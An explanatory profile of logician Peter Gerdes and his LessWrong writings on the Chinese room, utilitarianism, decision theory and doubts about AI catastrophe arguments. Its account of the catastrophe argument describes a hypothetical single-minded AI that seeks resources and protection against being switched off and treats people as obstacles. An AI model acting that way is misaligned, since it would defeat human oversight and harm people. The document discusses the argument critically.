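# Peter Gerdes on consciousness, rationality and the danger of AI

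## Who is Peter Gerdes, and where does he set out his views?

Peter Gerdes is a mathematical logician who works in computability theory, the study of which problems a computer could solve in principle and how the unsolvable ones compare with one another. He also writes about consciousness, what it means to reason well, and whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) threatens human survival. He comments on Scott Alexander's blogs Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten and runs a Substack newsletter, but much of his writing on these subjects is on the discussion site LessWrong, where he posts as TruePath. He writes there as a sceptic, doubting that there is a single correct way to reason. He also thinks that people who fear an AI catastrophe have put far more effort into preventing it than into stating clearly why they expect it.

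### His research

The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists nine publications in its entry *Peter M. Gerdes*. All are in computability theory, from *Computably enumerable equivalence relations* in 2001 to *Extending properly n-REA sets* in 2023.

A set of whole numbers is computable if some program can take any number and answer, correctly and in finite time, whether it belongs to the set. A set is computably enumerable if some program can list its members, even though nobody may ever learn from the list that a given number is missing. The classic example is the set of programs that eventually stop running. One can run all programs side by side and write down each one as it stops, but a program that is still running may stop later or never. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this set is not computable.

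Logicians rank undecidable sets by reducibility. A set A is reducible to a set B, written A ≤ B, if a program that could look up membership in B could decide membership in A. Three entries on Gerdes's list concern sets built in stages, each ranked at least as high as the one before. An n-REA set is the last set in a chain A₁ ≤ A₂ ≤ … ≤ Aₙ, where A₁ is computably enumerable and a program that can look up membership in each set can list the members of the next.

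Proofs in this field often have to build a set that meets infinitely many requirements, for example that, for every e, program number e does not decide the set. A step that meets one requirement can undo the work done for another, so the logician ranks the requirements and gives precedence to the one with higher priority. More elaborate proofs arrange the strategies for meeting these requirements on a branching tree, where each strategy assumes a particular outcome for the ones above it. The construction follows one branch at each stage. Logicians call the leftmost branch that it visits infinitely often the true path, and the strategies on that path are the ones whose assumptions are correct.

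### Is he TruePath?

Since 2010 Gerdes has maintained *rec-thy* (2010), a free add-on that prints the notation of computability theory in LaTeX, the typesetting system that most mathematicians use. He released version 4.5 in April 2025. He signs the README file in its public directory, *Directory macros/latex/contrib/rec-thy* (2010), as author and gives the address of his repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. The repository belongs to an account called TruePath.

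Gerdes uses the name TruePath on GitHub. The LessWrong account with that name could still belong to someone else, since anyone could have registered it and the profile gives no real name. But the name is a technical term from Gerdes's specialty (the package even has commands for priority trees), and the person who posts under it on LessWrong clearly knows the subject. In *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, an essay from October 2018, TruePath explains a philosophical point by comparing Turing machines with register machines, two of the formal models of computation that students of the field learn first.

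A comment from about April 2025 is more telling, because writing it takes some training. It concerns Löb's theorem, a result about Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. By this theorem, if the axioms prove "if φ is provable, then φ" for some statement φ, then they already prove φ itself. This looks odd, since "if it is provable, then it is so" seems harmless for any φ. TruePath explains it correctly in a few lines, as a working logician would. Within the axioms, "φ is provable" means only that some number encodes a proof of φ. But the axioms also fit structures that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers". If φ does not follow from the axioms, then in one of these structures φ is false, yet an infinite number counts as the code of a proof of φ. In that structure "if φ is provable, then φ" is false, so the axioms cannot prove it.

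Gerdes's authorship of the TruePath posts is an inference, but one strong enough to read them as his own. Two people with this background could have chosen the same name, but that is very unlikely.

### The rationalist community

Gerdes writes for what its members call the rationalist community. These are the people around LessWrong and Alexander's blogs who try to improve human reasoning, starting with their own, and many of them worry about AI. They take much of their vocabulary from probability theory, especially Bayes's rule, which prescribes how much a piece of evidence should change one's confidence in a claim. *Meta comment for LessWrong readers*, by a critic of the movement, traces its other ideas to AI research and simulation, the rational actor of economics, libertarian politics, evolutionary psychology and Peter Singer's utilitarian ethics. The critic says the movement wants to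 apply these ideas to everything from making a sandwich to saving the world, and finds tensions among them. For example, the forecasters it admires rely on intuition, while the theory assumes perfect players of a game.

Comment threads matter more in this community than on most websites. In *The Craft And The Codex*, Alexander compares his blog to a dojo where he and his readers practise judgement on one hard case after another. He adds that he constantly revises his opinions in response to comments, and that his occasional posts collecting the best ones reflect only part of this. A person can therefore take a real part in the community's debates without publishing a long essay, as Gerdes has largely done.

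### What he has written, and where

In October 2025, TruePath's LessWrong profile listed six posts spanning more than a decade. The site shows the age of older posts only in whole years, so most dates here are approximate. The score is the balance of readers' votes for and against.

| Post | Year | Score | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidence For Simulation* | 2012 | 20 | 25 |
| *Utilitarianism and Relativity Realism* | about 2014 | −5 | 31 |
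| *Decision Theory Anti-realism* | 2018 | 10 | 10 |
| *TruePath's Shortform* (a thread for brief notes) | about 2022 | 3 | 10 |
| *Estimating Returns to Intelligence vs Numbers, Strength and Looks* | about 2023 | 3 | 6 |
| *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?* | about 2023 | 8 | 14 |

These numbers are modest, and the posts did not start any large debate. One reader commented on the 2018 essay that it was disappointing how little attention it had received. That essay is the closest Gerdes comes to a full statement of one of his views. He copied it to LessWrong from a blog of his own, whose theme he gives as "rejecting rationality realism". He introduced it as a draft, saying he thought the ideas were solid but the presentation still needed work, and asked readers what to expand and what to cut.

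The rest consists of comments. Of the ten most recent on the profile in October 2025, seven are about the danger of AI, and the other three are about online advertising, variable names in computer code, and Löb's theorem. The longest is a reply, from about 2023, to an instalment of *AGI safety from first principles*, a series that tries to rebuild the case for concern from the ground up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) TruePath also comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The comments there are more often about ethics, such as whether future happiness counts for less than present happiness.

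Gerdes has not set out his whole position in any single text, so readers have to piece it together from his short replies to other people. These need to be read with caution, because a reply addresses a particular claim and leaves out what both sides already accept. He also writes his comments quickly, with typing errors, and a remark from 2014 may not reflect what he thought in 2025. Sometimes, though, the comments show how an idea developed. In about 2022 he asked in his Shortform thread how AI systems could keep improving themselves if it is so hard to control an improved system's goals, and presented this as a puzzle he could not resolve. About a year later he had turned the puzzle into a post and was defending it as an objection in his replies to readers.

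### The argument he writes against

Most of these comments assume familiarity with an argument that regular readers of LessWrong know well. Its best-known versions come from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong. The argument has four steps, and its conclusion depends on all of them.

It starts from the claim that superintelligence is possible. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The reasoning is that the human brain is a physical object of limited size and speed, and nothing suggests that evolution stopped at the highest intelligence that is physically possible.

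The next claim, orthogonality, is that a high level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. The word comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines are at right angles, so moving along one involves no movement along the other. Bostrom's stock example is an enormously capable machine whose only aim is to make paperclips. It might understand human morality perfectly well and still have no reason to act on it. If the claim is true, we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is right and then do it.

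Orthogonality concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal can exist, not how likely each one is. That likelihood depends on how people build and train the machine. Orthogonality also doesn't imply that an intelligent machine must have one overriding goal, a point TruePath insists on. In his wording, orthogonality means that rising intelligence does not push an agent towards any particular goal, and it is a separate assumption that a superintelligence will try to maximise something simple. He accepts orthogonality and argues from it that, because there are so many possible goals, an AI is very unlikely to end up with the one goal of making later AIs as intelligent as possible. But orthogonality alone doesn't support that conclusion. To call any one goal improbable, we would also need to know something about how training selects among the possible goals.

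The separate assumption is the third step. A superintelligence, according to the argument, will pursue its goal single-mindedly, in every situation and by whatever means work best. Its defenders usually express this with a utility function, a rule u that gives every possible outcome o a score. For each action a that is open to it, the agent works out the expected score

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o),

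which is the score of each outcome multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the agent does a, added up over all outcomes. It then takes the action with the highest total. If u counts only paperclips, human welfare enters the sum only where it affects the number of paperclips. Money, computing power and protection against being switched off raise the total for almost any u, so an agent of this kind would seek them whatever its goal happened to be, and people who stood in its way would be an obstacle. Much of the threat comes from this step. A machine with odd goals that it pursued half-heartedly, or only in familiar surroundings, would be far easier to live with, and Gerdes doubts that intelligence by itself makes a machine any more single-minded than that.

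The last step concerns speed. A machine that is better than its makers at designing AI can design a better machine, which can design a better one again. This is called recursive self-improvement, or FOOM on LessWrong when it is very fast. People may get many chances to notice and correct a badly chosen goal while the system is still weak if the process takes decades, but they get none if it takes days or weeks. Defenders of the argument therefore need to say how fast AI will improve, as well as that it will, and Gerdes complains that they seldom do.

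## What does he say about consciousness and machines?

None of the four steps in the argument for catastrophe involves consciousness. A machine that single-mindedly pursued paperclips would be just as dangerous if it felt nothing. Gerdes treats consciousness as a separate subject, and his fullest remarks on it are a few LessWrong comments from 2018 about the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In them he explains what he takes the question about machines to be, but he does not say whether any AI system is conscious or could become so.

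### The Chinese room

Searle published the argument in 1980. He pictures himself in a closed room with a computer program written out as a list of rules, while people outside push notes in Chinese under the door. He knows no Chinese. He compares the shapes of the characters with the rules and sends back whatever string the rules prescribe, and his answers are so good that the people outside think there is a Chinese speaker in the room. The argument then runs as follows:

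1. Suppose that running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese.
2. Searle, following the rules by hand, runs the program just as a computer would.
3. So something in the room understands Chinese.
4. But nothing in the room does.
5. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

According to *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument's narrow conclusion is that a program may make a computer appear to understand language without giving it real understanding.

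Most of the debate is about whether anything in the room understands Chinese. Searle doesn't, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the notes he makes while following them. According to the "systems reply", the whole system understands Chinese, much as a Chinese speaker understands the language although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that his head would then hold a second mind that understands Chinese, and that he cannot notice its thoughts.

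### What Gerdes thinks the argument is about

Gerdes was responding to *The semiosis reply to the Chinese room argument*, a LessWrong post that suggests the right program could teach Chinese to the person who runs it. Its example is a woman who has never seen writing and has only the text of *The Adventures of Pinocchio*, a string of 211,627 characters. By following a pattern-finding program, she works out that "P" and "p" belong together, then that "said", "cried" and "asked" occur in similar places. Eventually she can write something like "I said" and mean it.

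Gerdes replied that this misses Searle's point, because the person in the room is never supposed to learn Chinese. If anything there knows the language, it is the whole system. He wrote that the dispute is over whether there is "some conscious entity corresponding to the system" that has the experience of understanding the words, not over whether a program could produce the right answers, which nobody denies. Experience here means what it feels like to see, suffer or understand something.

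The author answered that Gerdes was confusing the argument with the systems reply. Gerdes replied that he had taken two years of Searle's graduate seminars on the philosophy of mind and had discussed the argument with him at length. According to Gerdes, Searle thinks that meaning depends on experience. Someone who speaks Chinese, rather than just parroting it, has certain experiences while using the words. Because Searle does all the work of interpreting the instructions, it seems weird that the system would have experiences that he lacks.

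Gerdes is right about the structure of the argument. Even if the woman learned to write from *Pinocchio*, she would have used a human mind, so her success wouldn't show that the program alone produces understanding. His emphasis on experience is more open to dispute. In the passages the author quoted from the 1980 paper, Searle speaks only of understanding. He made the link between meaning and consciousness explicit in later work. Some philosophers use "understanding" for an ability, such as connecting words with things and reasoning correctly about them. A machine could have that ability without feeling anything. On Gerdes's reading, this would not answer Searle, because Searle already grants the machine the right behaviour.

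All this is Gerdes's account of his teacher. He gives his own opinion in a parenthesis in his first comment, where he says Searle presents the idea that the whole system knows Chinese as unpalatable, "but not convincingly IMO". He therefore doesn't think the thought experiment shows that the system lacks understanding. This doesn't mean he thinks the system does understand. Someone can reject Searle's argument and still doubt that computers have experiences, for example because they think experience depends on the biology of the brain.

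### Can a machine's answers settle the matter?

Scott Alexander makes a related point about current AI in *The New AI Consciousness Paper*. Because AI systems imitate human text, and people nearly always describe themselves as conscious, a system will often say that it is conscious too. Companies don't want to alarm their customers, so they instruct it to deny it. Alexander concludes that, because of these two biases, neither a yes nor a no is really believable.

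Searle's point, as Gerdes explains it, is that even if nobody had interfered with the answers and no Chinese speaker could fault them, they would leave open whether the system experiences anything. Behaviour is still some evidence of consciousness. We judge that other people are conscious partly by what they do and say, but we also know that they have brains like ours, which a room full of rules does not.

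Experts who know these arguments well still disagree about the prospects for conscious AI. The philosopher Schwitzgebel devotes a chapter of *AI and Consciousness* (2025) to the Chinese room and the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In a 2026 draft of the work, he writes that many leading experts see a substantial probability of conscious AI in the near term, and that they are unlikely to have missed some simple objection. He also lists prominent theorists, including Searle, who think conscious AI is a distant prospect if it is possible at all. Philosophers have known the Chinese room for more than four decades, so this split fits Gerdes's view that the argument isn't decisive.

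Gerdes came close to the question of machine experience in his 2012 post *Evidence For Simulation*, where he asks how we could find out whether our universe is a computer simulation. He suggests looking for traces of the shortcuts programmers take when computing power is limited, and says in a reply to a reader that such traces could give us strong reasons to believe we are simulated. Since we have experiences, if we are part of a program, either a program can produce experience or our minds are connected to the simulation from outside. Gerdes doesn't discuss which, so we can't tell from the post whether he thinks a computer could be conscious.

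### Why experience matters to him

The answer would matter a great deal on Gerdes's moral view. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum he calls himself a pure utilitarian, and in another he describes utilitarianism as the belief that total utility determines which possible worlds are preferable. Utility here means happiness minus suffering, unlike the utility function in the previous section, which could score anything, even paperclips. A machine's suffering would therefore count just as a person's does, but its intelligence alone would add nothing to the total.

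Gerdes says that if he were a hermit with no friends or relatives, and he vanished and was replaced by an equally happy person, the world would be just as good. He would still selfishly prefer to go on living. Critics of utilitarianism object that this treats people only as containers for happiness, when the hermit has lost everything he had. One could avoid the conclusion by counting the satisfaction of people's wishes instead of their happiness, since the hermit wished to live. Gerdes calls that position coherent but sees nothing that requires him to hold it. He separates what he wants for himself from his judgement of how good a world is, and admits that he often acts on what he wants.

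He is equally unmoved by the charge that utilitarianism can defeat itself. Imagine aliens who will torture everyone if anybody believes in it. The best outcome would then be a world without utilitarians, and Gerdes says that a utilitarian should simply accept this. For him the theory ranks outcomes, and it can rank them correctly even where believing it would do harm. (He is more cautious about calling people irrational if they reject it.)

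Experience also matters to him in practical questions. In one comment he complains that medicine treats mental suffering as less important than physical disability. He says doctors will agree to a risky procedure to save a patient's physical abilities, but not to relieve mental illness. He offers no data, but suspects this is because families can see a death but can't experience the patient's suffering, and so are more likely to sue when a patient dies.

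To add up happiness and suffering, a utilitarian has to know how they combine within a single moment. Another commenter had suggested that a pain is less bad when the person feels pleasure at the same time. Gerdes thinks instead that the pain itself hurts less. Being whipped in sexual play feels different from being whipped in another setting, and patients on opiates still notice the sensation of pain but mind it less. He suggests that the brain chemicals that pleasure releases may blunt pain in the same way.

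The difference affects the total. Suppose a pain counts for −10 on its own and a pleasure for +6. If the two add, the moment is worth −4. But if the pleasure also reduces the pain to −5, the moment is worth +1, and anyone who had measured the two separately and added them would wrongly conclude that the moment was bad overall. The opiate example shows that a sensation can occur without its usual unpleasantness, but not that ordinary pleasures work like opiates, which Gerdes raises as a question.

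He is also wary of measuring pleasure and pain by what people will seek out or endure. Evolution shaped that willingness, and he worries that using it as a measure confuses reward with pleasure. An addict, for example, may try hard to get a drug they no longer enjoy.

If only the experience counts, its source shouldn't matter. Gerdes treats stimulating the brain directly to produce pleasure as a good, while LessWrong users call it wireheading and use it as a stock example of getting what we value wrong. In an essay from about 2014, he assumes everyone would agree, given suitable background conditions, that the world is better if a device in the brain of a comatose but conscious person delivers bursts of euphoria. People who also value achievement or contact with reality might agree about the coma patient and still refuse such a device for themselves.

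### Two implants and the theory of relativity

That essay, *Utilitarianism and Relativity Realism*, uses the device to argue that physics poses a problem for utilitarians. According to special relativity, observers who move relative to one another disagree about how much time passes between two events, and sometimes about which came first. Most physicists conclude that no observer's account is the true one. Gerdes calls this realism about relativity, and argues that it conflicts with the belief that an improvement is better if it comes sooner, other things being equal.

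He imagines two comatose people with implants. Ten minutes after surgery, one implant starts giving a burst of euphoria every second, and the other starts giving a burst of discomfort every second. He sets the strengths of the bursts so that together they leave the world neither better nor worse. If the discomfort started ten minutes later, the world would be better.

Now the two people are on spaceships that pass each other at great speed, and both receive their implants at the moment of passing. Seen from either ship, clocks on the other run slow by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), where v is their relative speed and c the speed of light. Gerdes chooses a speed at which this factor is one half, about 87 per cent of the speed of light. The bursts then occur at these times after the ships pass:

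| Measured from | Euphoria | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| the ship with the euphoria implant | from 10 minutes, every second | from 20 minutes, every 2 seconds |
| the ship with the discomfort implant | from 20 minutes, every 2 seconds | from 10 minutes, every second |

In the first ship's frame of reference, the euphoria comes earlier and more often, so the implants make the world better, while in the second ship's frame they make it worse. These can't both be true, and if neither frame is privileged, nothing determines which one is. Gerdes concludes that the only decent solution is to give up realism about relativity and suppose that there is one true state of rest, although no experiment could detect it. He argues that this fits the evidence because the equations give the same predictions whether or not such a state exists.

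Readers were mostly unpersuaded. One said that you can't learn physics by doing moral philosophy. Another defended the form of the argument: if a physical theory implies something about ethics that you are confident is false, you should have less confidence in the theory. This is valid, but the contradiction also counts against the moral assumptions, which are much less secure than relativity. Even if there were a true state of rest, nobody could tell which ship was closer to it, so nobody could know whether the implants had made the world better.

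The most effective objection was to measure time as the people themselves experience it. The time that passes on a person's own clock, which physicists call proper time, is the same for every observer. Gerdes had considered part of this idea. He says that if a moving person's pain lasts twice as long by our clock, it need be no worse, because it passes at half the rate. But he still dates the start of the pain by our clock. If a burst at time t counts for e^(−rt), with r > 0, then from the first ship the total value is

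Σ e^(−r(600 + k)) − Σ e^(−r(1200 + 2k)), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …,

with times in seconds. This is positive, and the second ship gives the same number with a minus sign. If we take t from each person's own clock, both sums become Σ e^(−r(600 + k)) and the total is zero from either ship. *Moral relativity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also uses proper time as the consistent measure, and argues that people who discount future welfare have overlooked relativity.

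Part of the puzzle remains if the universe lasts forever. Gerdes preferred earlier improvements because, in an endless future, curing cancer now and curing it in ten centuries both lead to infinite total happiness, so comparing totals doesn't make the earlier cure better. One reader answered that delay is bad because people suffer in the meantime. That answer requires no preference for early happiness, but it compares two futures moment by moment, and observers in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same moment. The count of euphoric bursts stays ahead forever as measured from the first ship, while the count of discomforts stays ahead forever as measured from the second. Later philosophical work on infinite value resolves this conflict by changing how the moral theories add things up, without changing the physics.

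In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gerdes rejects the idea that happiness counts for less merely because it comes later. He says people consider it only because they worry about the paradoxes of infinite utility, which was his own reason for considering it in the essay. He adds that it is a mistake to draw conclusions about what is good from the properties we would like morality to have. In the essay he goes further and draws a conclusion about physics from those properties.

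## Does he think there is one correct way to reason?

No. Gerdes thinks that once a person's beliefs are consistent, no further fact makes one way of forming beliefs or making choices the rational one. He defended this position on LessWrong in 2018, in a comment about belief and an essay about choice.

The comment was a reply to Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had labelled the opposing view "realism about rationality". Ngo contrasted momentum, which physicists can define in an equation, with evolutionary fitness, which depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings. A realist in Ngo's sense expects intelligence to be more like momentum. Gerdes agreed that many rationalists think this way, but he defined realism as the belief that there is a fact about how best to form beliefs, or to act, in response to a given set of experiences. The two claims are separate,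 since someone could discover a simple theory of how minds work and still not know how anyone ought to reason.

### Being less wrong

Gerdes accepts that our beliefs should be consistent enough to avoid a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone is 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% sure that it won't. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever the weather. Beyond avoiding Dutch books, Gerdes holds that no rule for forming beliefs is less wrong than another in every possible world.

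A common measure of error shows what he means. It is the sum of the squared gaps between each degree of belief and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). The person above scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Someone who gives each possibility 50% scores 0.50, and so is less wrong either way. A third person, who gives rain 90% and no rain 10%, scores 0.02 if it rains and 1.62 if it doesn't. The last two people are both consistent, and which of them is less wrong depends on whether it rains.

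Gerdes says that when he raised this with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, they replied that we can still try to be less wrong. He agrees, but says realists mean more than that by rationality. If God exists, someone who believes in God dogmatically is less wrong than a careful agnostic, so anyone who still wants to call the dogmatist irrational needs some other standard.

Yudkowsky and Hanson's reply is better than Gerdes allows, because we can judge the method as well as the belief. If children all over the world cling to whatever religion their parents taught them, they will contradict one another, and many of them must be wrong. Dogmatism is therefore an unreliable way to find out about God, even for someone who happened to be taught the truth. That is a fact about our world, and it doesn't require a rule that works in every possible world.

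Gerdes could answer that our verdict on a method depends on how we describe it. "Believe what your parents taught you" often fails, but "believe what your Christian parents taught you about God" rarely does if Christianity is true. Philosophers call this the generality problem and have no agreed solution. So trying to be less wrong gives us grounds to criticise the dogmatist, but it doesn't identify one correct rule.

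He is cautious about calling people irrational for rejecting utilitarianism, which fits this view. If rationality requires only consistency, two people can disagree about ethics forever without either reasoning badly.

### Percentages and priors

In a 2016 comment, Gerdes objected to stating percentages without a model. Rationalists like to express their uncertainty in numbers. The LessWrong post *Say It Loud*, for example, recommends giving a 70% probability that the sky is green rather than hedging every clause about its colour.

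Two people can give the same probability but hold very different opinions. Suppose both say a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. One has watched it land heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, while the other has never seen it tossed and thinks every possible bias equally likely. If it now lands heads three times in a row, the first person should still say about 50%, but the second should say 80%. A listener therefore needs to know which opinion the number reflects.

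Still, a number is easier to check than a hedge. If someone makes many forecasts, we can see whether the things they call 70% likely happen about seven times in ten, even if they never explain their model. This doesn't help with a question that comes up only once, such as whether our universe is a computer simulation.

Bostrom had approached that question by reasoning about how many simulations there are likely to be. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, summarises his conclusion as being that we should take the possibility seriously unless we are confident that advanced civilisations are extremely rare or hardly ever simulate their ancestors. In *Evidence For Simulation*, Gerdes proposed looking instead for physical evidence of programmers' shortcuts. This partly answers the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's complaint, in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*,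 that the hypothesis is lazy because it does not really help to explain the world.

Evidence can count against any hypothesis that it can support. If finding shortcuts would make a simulation more probable, searching carefully and finding none should make it less probable. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that physics nearly rules the hypothesis out, because a simulation made from a discrete grid of bits could not reproduce the symmetries of relativity. Aaronson disagrees that physics poses any special difficulty for it.

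In later replies, Gerdes discussed simplicity and priors (a prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence). His scepticism creates a problem for the proposal. Suppose physicists find a pattern that is 10,000 times more likely in a simulation than in an unsimulated universe. By Bayes's rule, someone who started at one in a thousand should become about 91% sure that we are simulated, while someone who started at one in a million should be only 1% sure. Neither is open to a Dutch book. If no prior is correct, the pattern is a strong reason to believe in a simulation only for people who already took the idea fairly seriously.

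A common remedy is to give simpler hypotheses higher priors, measuring a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates its predictions. But that length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which can still be large enough to reverse the order of any two hypotheses. Someone who wants a uniquely correct prior would therefore first have to find a uniquely correct language.

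Gerdes's search for shortcuts is also open to an objection similar to one Birch makes against Bostrom. Birch says Bostrom's argument is selectively sceptical, because it relies on what we know about the physical limits of computation while doubting other things we seem to know just as well. Gerdes's search assumes that the simulators cut corners as our programmers do, but everything we know about programming comes from inside the universe that may be simulated.

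### Newcomb's problem

In *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, Gerdes applies the same scepticism to choice. A decision theory is a formal account of which choice is rational, given what someone believes and wants. The main theories nearly always agree in everyday life, so philosophers compare them on strange cases, most famously Newcomb's problem.

You have two boxes in front of you. One is transparent and contains $1,000, and the other is opaque. You may take only the opaque box or both. Yesterday a predictor that is right 99% of the time guessed what you would do. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both.

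| | It expected one box | It expected both |
|---|---|---|
| **You take one** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **You take both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you weigh each outcome by its probability given that you make the choice. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so you should take one. This holds as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

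Under causal decision theory (CDT), you count only what your choice causes. The $1,000,000 is already in the box or it isn't, and your choice can't change that. If q is the probability that it is there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so you gain $1,000 by taking both, whatever q is.

### Why he thinks neither theory is right

Gerdes thinks we can't always settle this by seeing which theory leads to better outcomes for the people who follow it, because that test is clear only in ordinary cases. We usually picture a decision as a tree, with a branch for each option. The agent is free to take any branch, and everything that happened earlier stays the same whichever one it takes. This picture doesn't fit Newcomb's problem, where the earlier contents of the box depend on the later choice. According to Gerdes, we have to treat the choice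 in that problem as free while also assuming that it isn't.

He illustrates this with a joke. You fall off the Empire State Building, and as you pass the fifth floor you consult Floating Decision Theory, under which you should float gently to the ground. Floating would certainly have the better outcome, but that doesn't support the theory, because you can't float. Gerdes says a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem likewise can't take two boxes, because something must already fix what they will do for the prediction to be possible.

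Readers objected that this misunderstands choice. One said that a decision theory should tell us how to handle the options we have, and if floating were among them we should float. Another pointed out that a self-driving car decides where to go even though its code determines the decision, and saw no reason to treat people differently. Gerdes concedes that physics determines every real choice, apart from quantum randomness. The puzzle also remains when the predictor is right only 99% of the time, which leaves both choices possible.

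His argument doesn't depend on the comparison with floating, however. To say that one choice is better than another, we have to imagine the agent choosing differently, and we can imagine that in several ways. Gerdes lists eight. Here are four of them, with the choice that each favours in Newcomb's problem:

| What we compare | Better choice |
|---|---|
| What happens if a miracle overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice | Both boxes |
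| How actual agents do, grouped by what they choose | One box |
| What happens if a miracle changes the agent's programming when it is first written | One box |
| How programmers' agents do, grouped by the choice the programmers build in | One box |

Gerdes works out the first two answers himself. The others follow if the predictor bases its guess on the agent's programming.

The last three don't always agree. In one example, a gene causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Non-smokers live longer on average, so not smoking looks better if we group people by what they choose. But a miracle that made someone a non-smoker and left the gene alone wouldn't help them. Gerdes adds cases where demons punish agents for using a particular theory, even if another theory would have led to the same choice.

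He concludes that once we say exactly which comparison we mean, there is nothing left to debate. Causal decision theory (CDT) by definition gives the best results if we imagine choices as small miracles. He calls this a strong first case against realism rather than a proof, and says realists must show what it leaves out.

### Could there still be a best theory?

Gerdes compares decision theories to models of computation. Nobody asks whether Turing machines or register machines are the *true* model, and people use whichever suits the problem. One reader replied that mathematicians can still prove which models are equivalent and which are more powerful, and expected the same for decision theories. The comparison is awkward for an anti-realist, because Turing machines, register machines and many other models turned out to compute the same functions. That agreement is a large part of why logicians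 think they discovered what computation is. CDT and EDT don't agree in this way, which supports Gerdes's conclusion but weakens his analogy.

Some researchers hope for a similar discovery about agents. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) compares this work to computability theory, which people could develop largely without experiments. A commenter replies that computation may be an exception, and that most things we understand intuitively don't have such a neat theory.

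In a comment on Gerdes's essay, another reader compared decision theory to chemistry before the discovery of elements and molecules. People then had several rough ways of thinking about materials and might have supposed that none was best, until modern chemistry proved far more useful. A reader who sided with Gerdes replied that the comparison works only if the purpose is to build useful agents or make predictions. People also argue about whether EDT gives them a reason to cooperate with beings in other universes, which sounds like a dispute about what is really rational.

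The best candidate for a discovery of this kind is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017. An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure, and asks which output would have the best results wherever that procedure, or an accurate prediction of it, occurs. In Newcomb's problem it takes one box, because the predictor in effect ran the same procedure yesterday, and it gets more money than a CDT agent. In the gene example it smokes, because the gene doesn't depend on the procedure, while an EDT agent, at least on the usual reading, gives up smoking without any benefit. An FDT agent also cooperates with an identical program, since the other program will make the same choice.

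Yudkowsky and Soares also have an answer to Gerdes's demons. They accept that no theory can do well against someone who punishes people for using it, so they compare theories only on fair problems, where the payoff depends on what an agent would do, not on how it reasons. If one theory did at least as well as its rivals on every fair problem, it would be odd to say it was no better than them.

But they still have to say what doing well means. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in one only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 in the other when you see the million. If you do see the million, FDT tells you to leave the $1,000, although you could take it and lose nothing. Agents built this way usually end up rich, but an agent already looking at the money would do better to take both. So FDT does better if we compare ways of building agents, but worse if we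 compare acts, which is the kind of ambiguity Gerdes describes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he thinks the theory is wrong. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to keep FDT's advice without treating FDT as a rival theory of choice. On that account, a person who leaves the $1,000 is doing something like cooperating with their past self.

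A later essay, *Realism and rationality* (Garfinkel, 2019), turns the argument against anti-realists. It argues that rejecting realism creates more problems for the rationalist community than its members generally admit. If there are no facts about what we should do, it is hard to see why they worry about being uncertain of those facts, or why they research which decision theory is right. Garfinkel suggests they may be like an atheist who enthusiastically joins theological debates. Gerdes can accept much of this, since he thinks many of those debates are confused. He compares the useful ones to arguments about the best programming language, which people can settle once they say what they want to use the language for.

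Ngo, whose post prompted Gerdes's comment, said in a 2025 comment on Altair's essay that he now holds something very close to the realism he once criticised. He thinks we should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. But even a successful physics of agents might not settle Gerdes's question. It could predict who takes one box and how much money they leave with, and people could still disagree about whether those choices were rational.

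## Why does he find the argument for AI catastrophe unconvincing?

Gerdes thinks the argument for catastrophe is too loose to justify people's confidence in it or the effort they put in because of it, though he doesn't claim that advanced AI will be safe. In a LessWrong comment from about 2022, TruePath asked people to make the case "much more rigorous" before putting so many resources into alignment, the problem of getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend.

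Some people have tried to state the case precisely. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the argument for existential risk ("x-risk") step by step and then lists the gaps she sees in it. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, discusses a version with two premises: AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and if they become extremely powerful they will destroy humanity. The conclusion follows from these premises, but nearly all the disagreement is about the second. Gerdes wants reasons to believe premises like that one, stated precisely enough to test.

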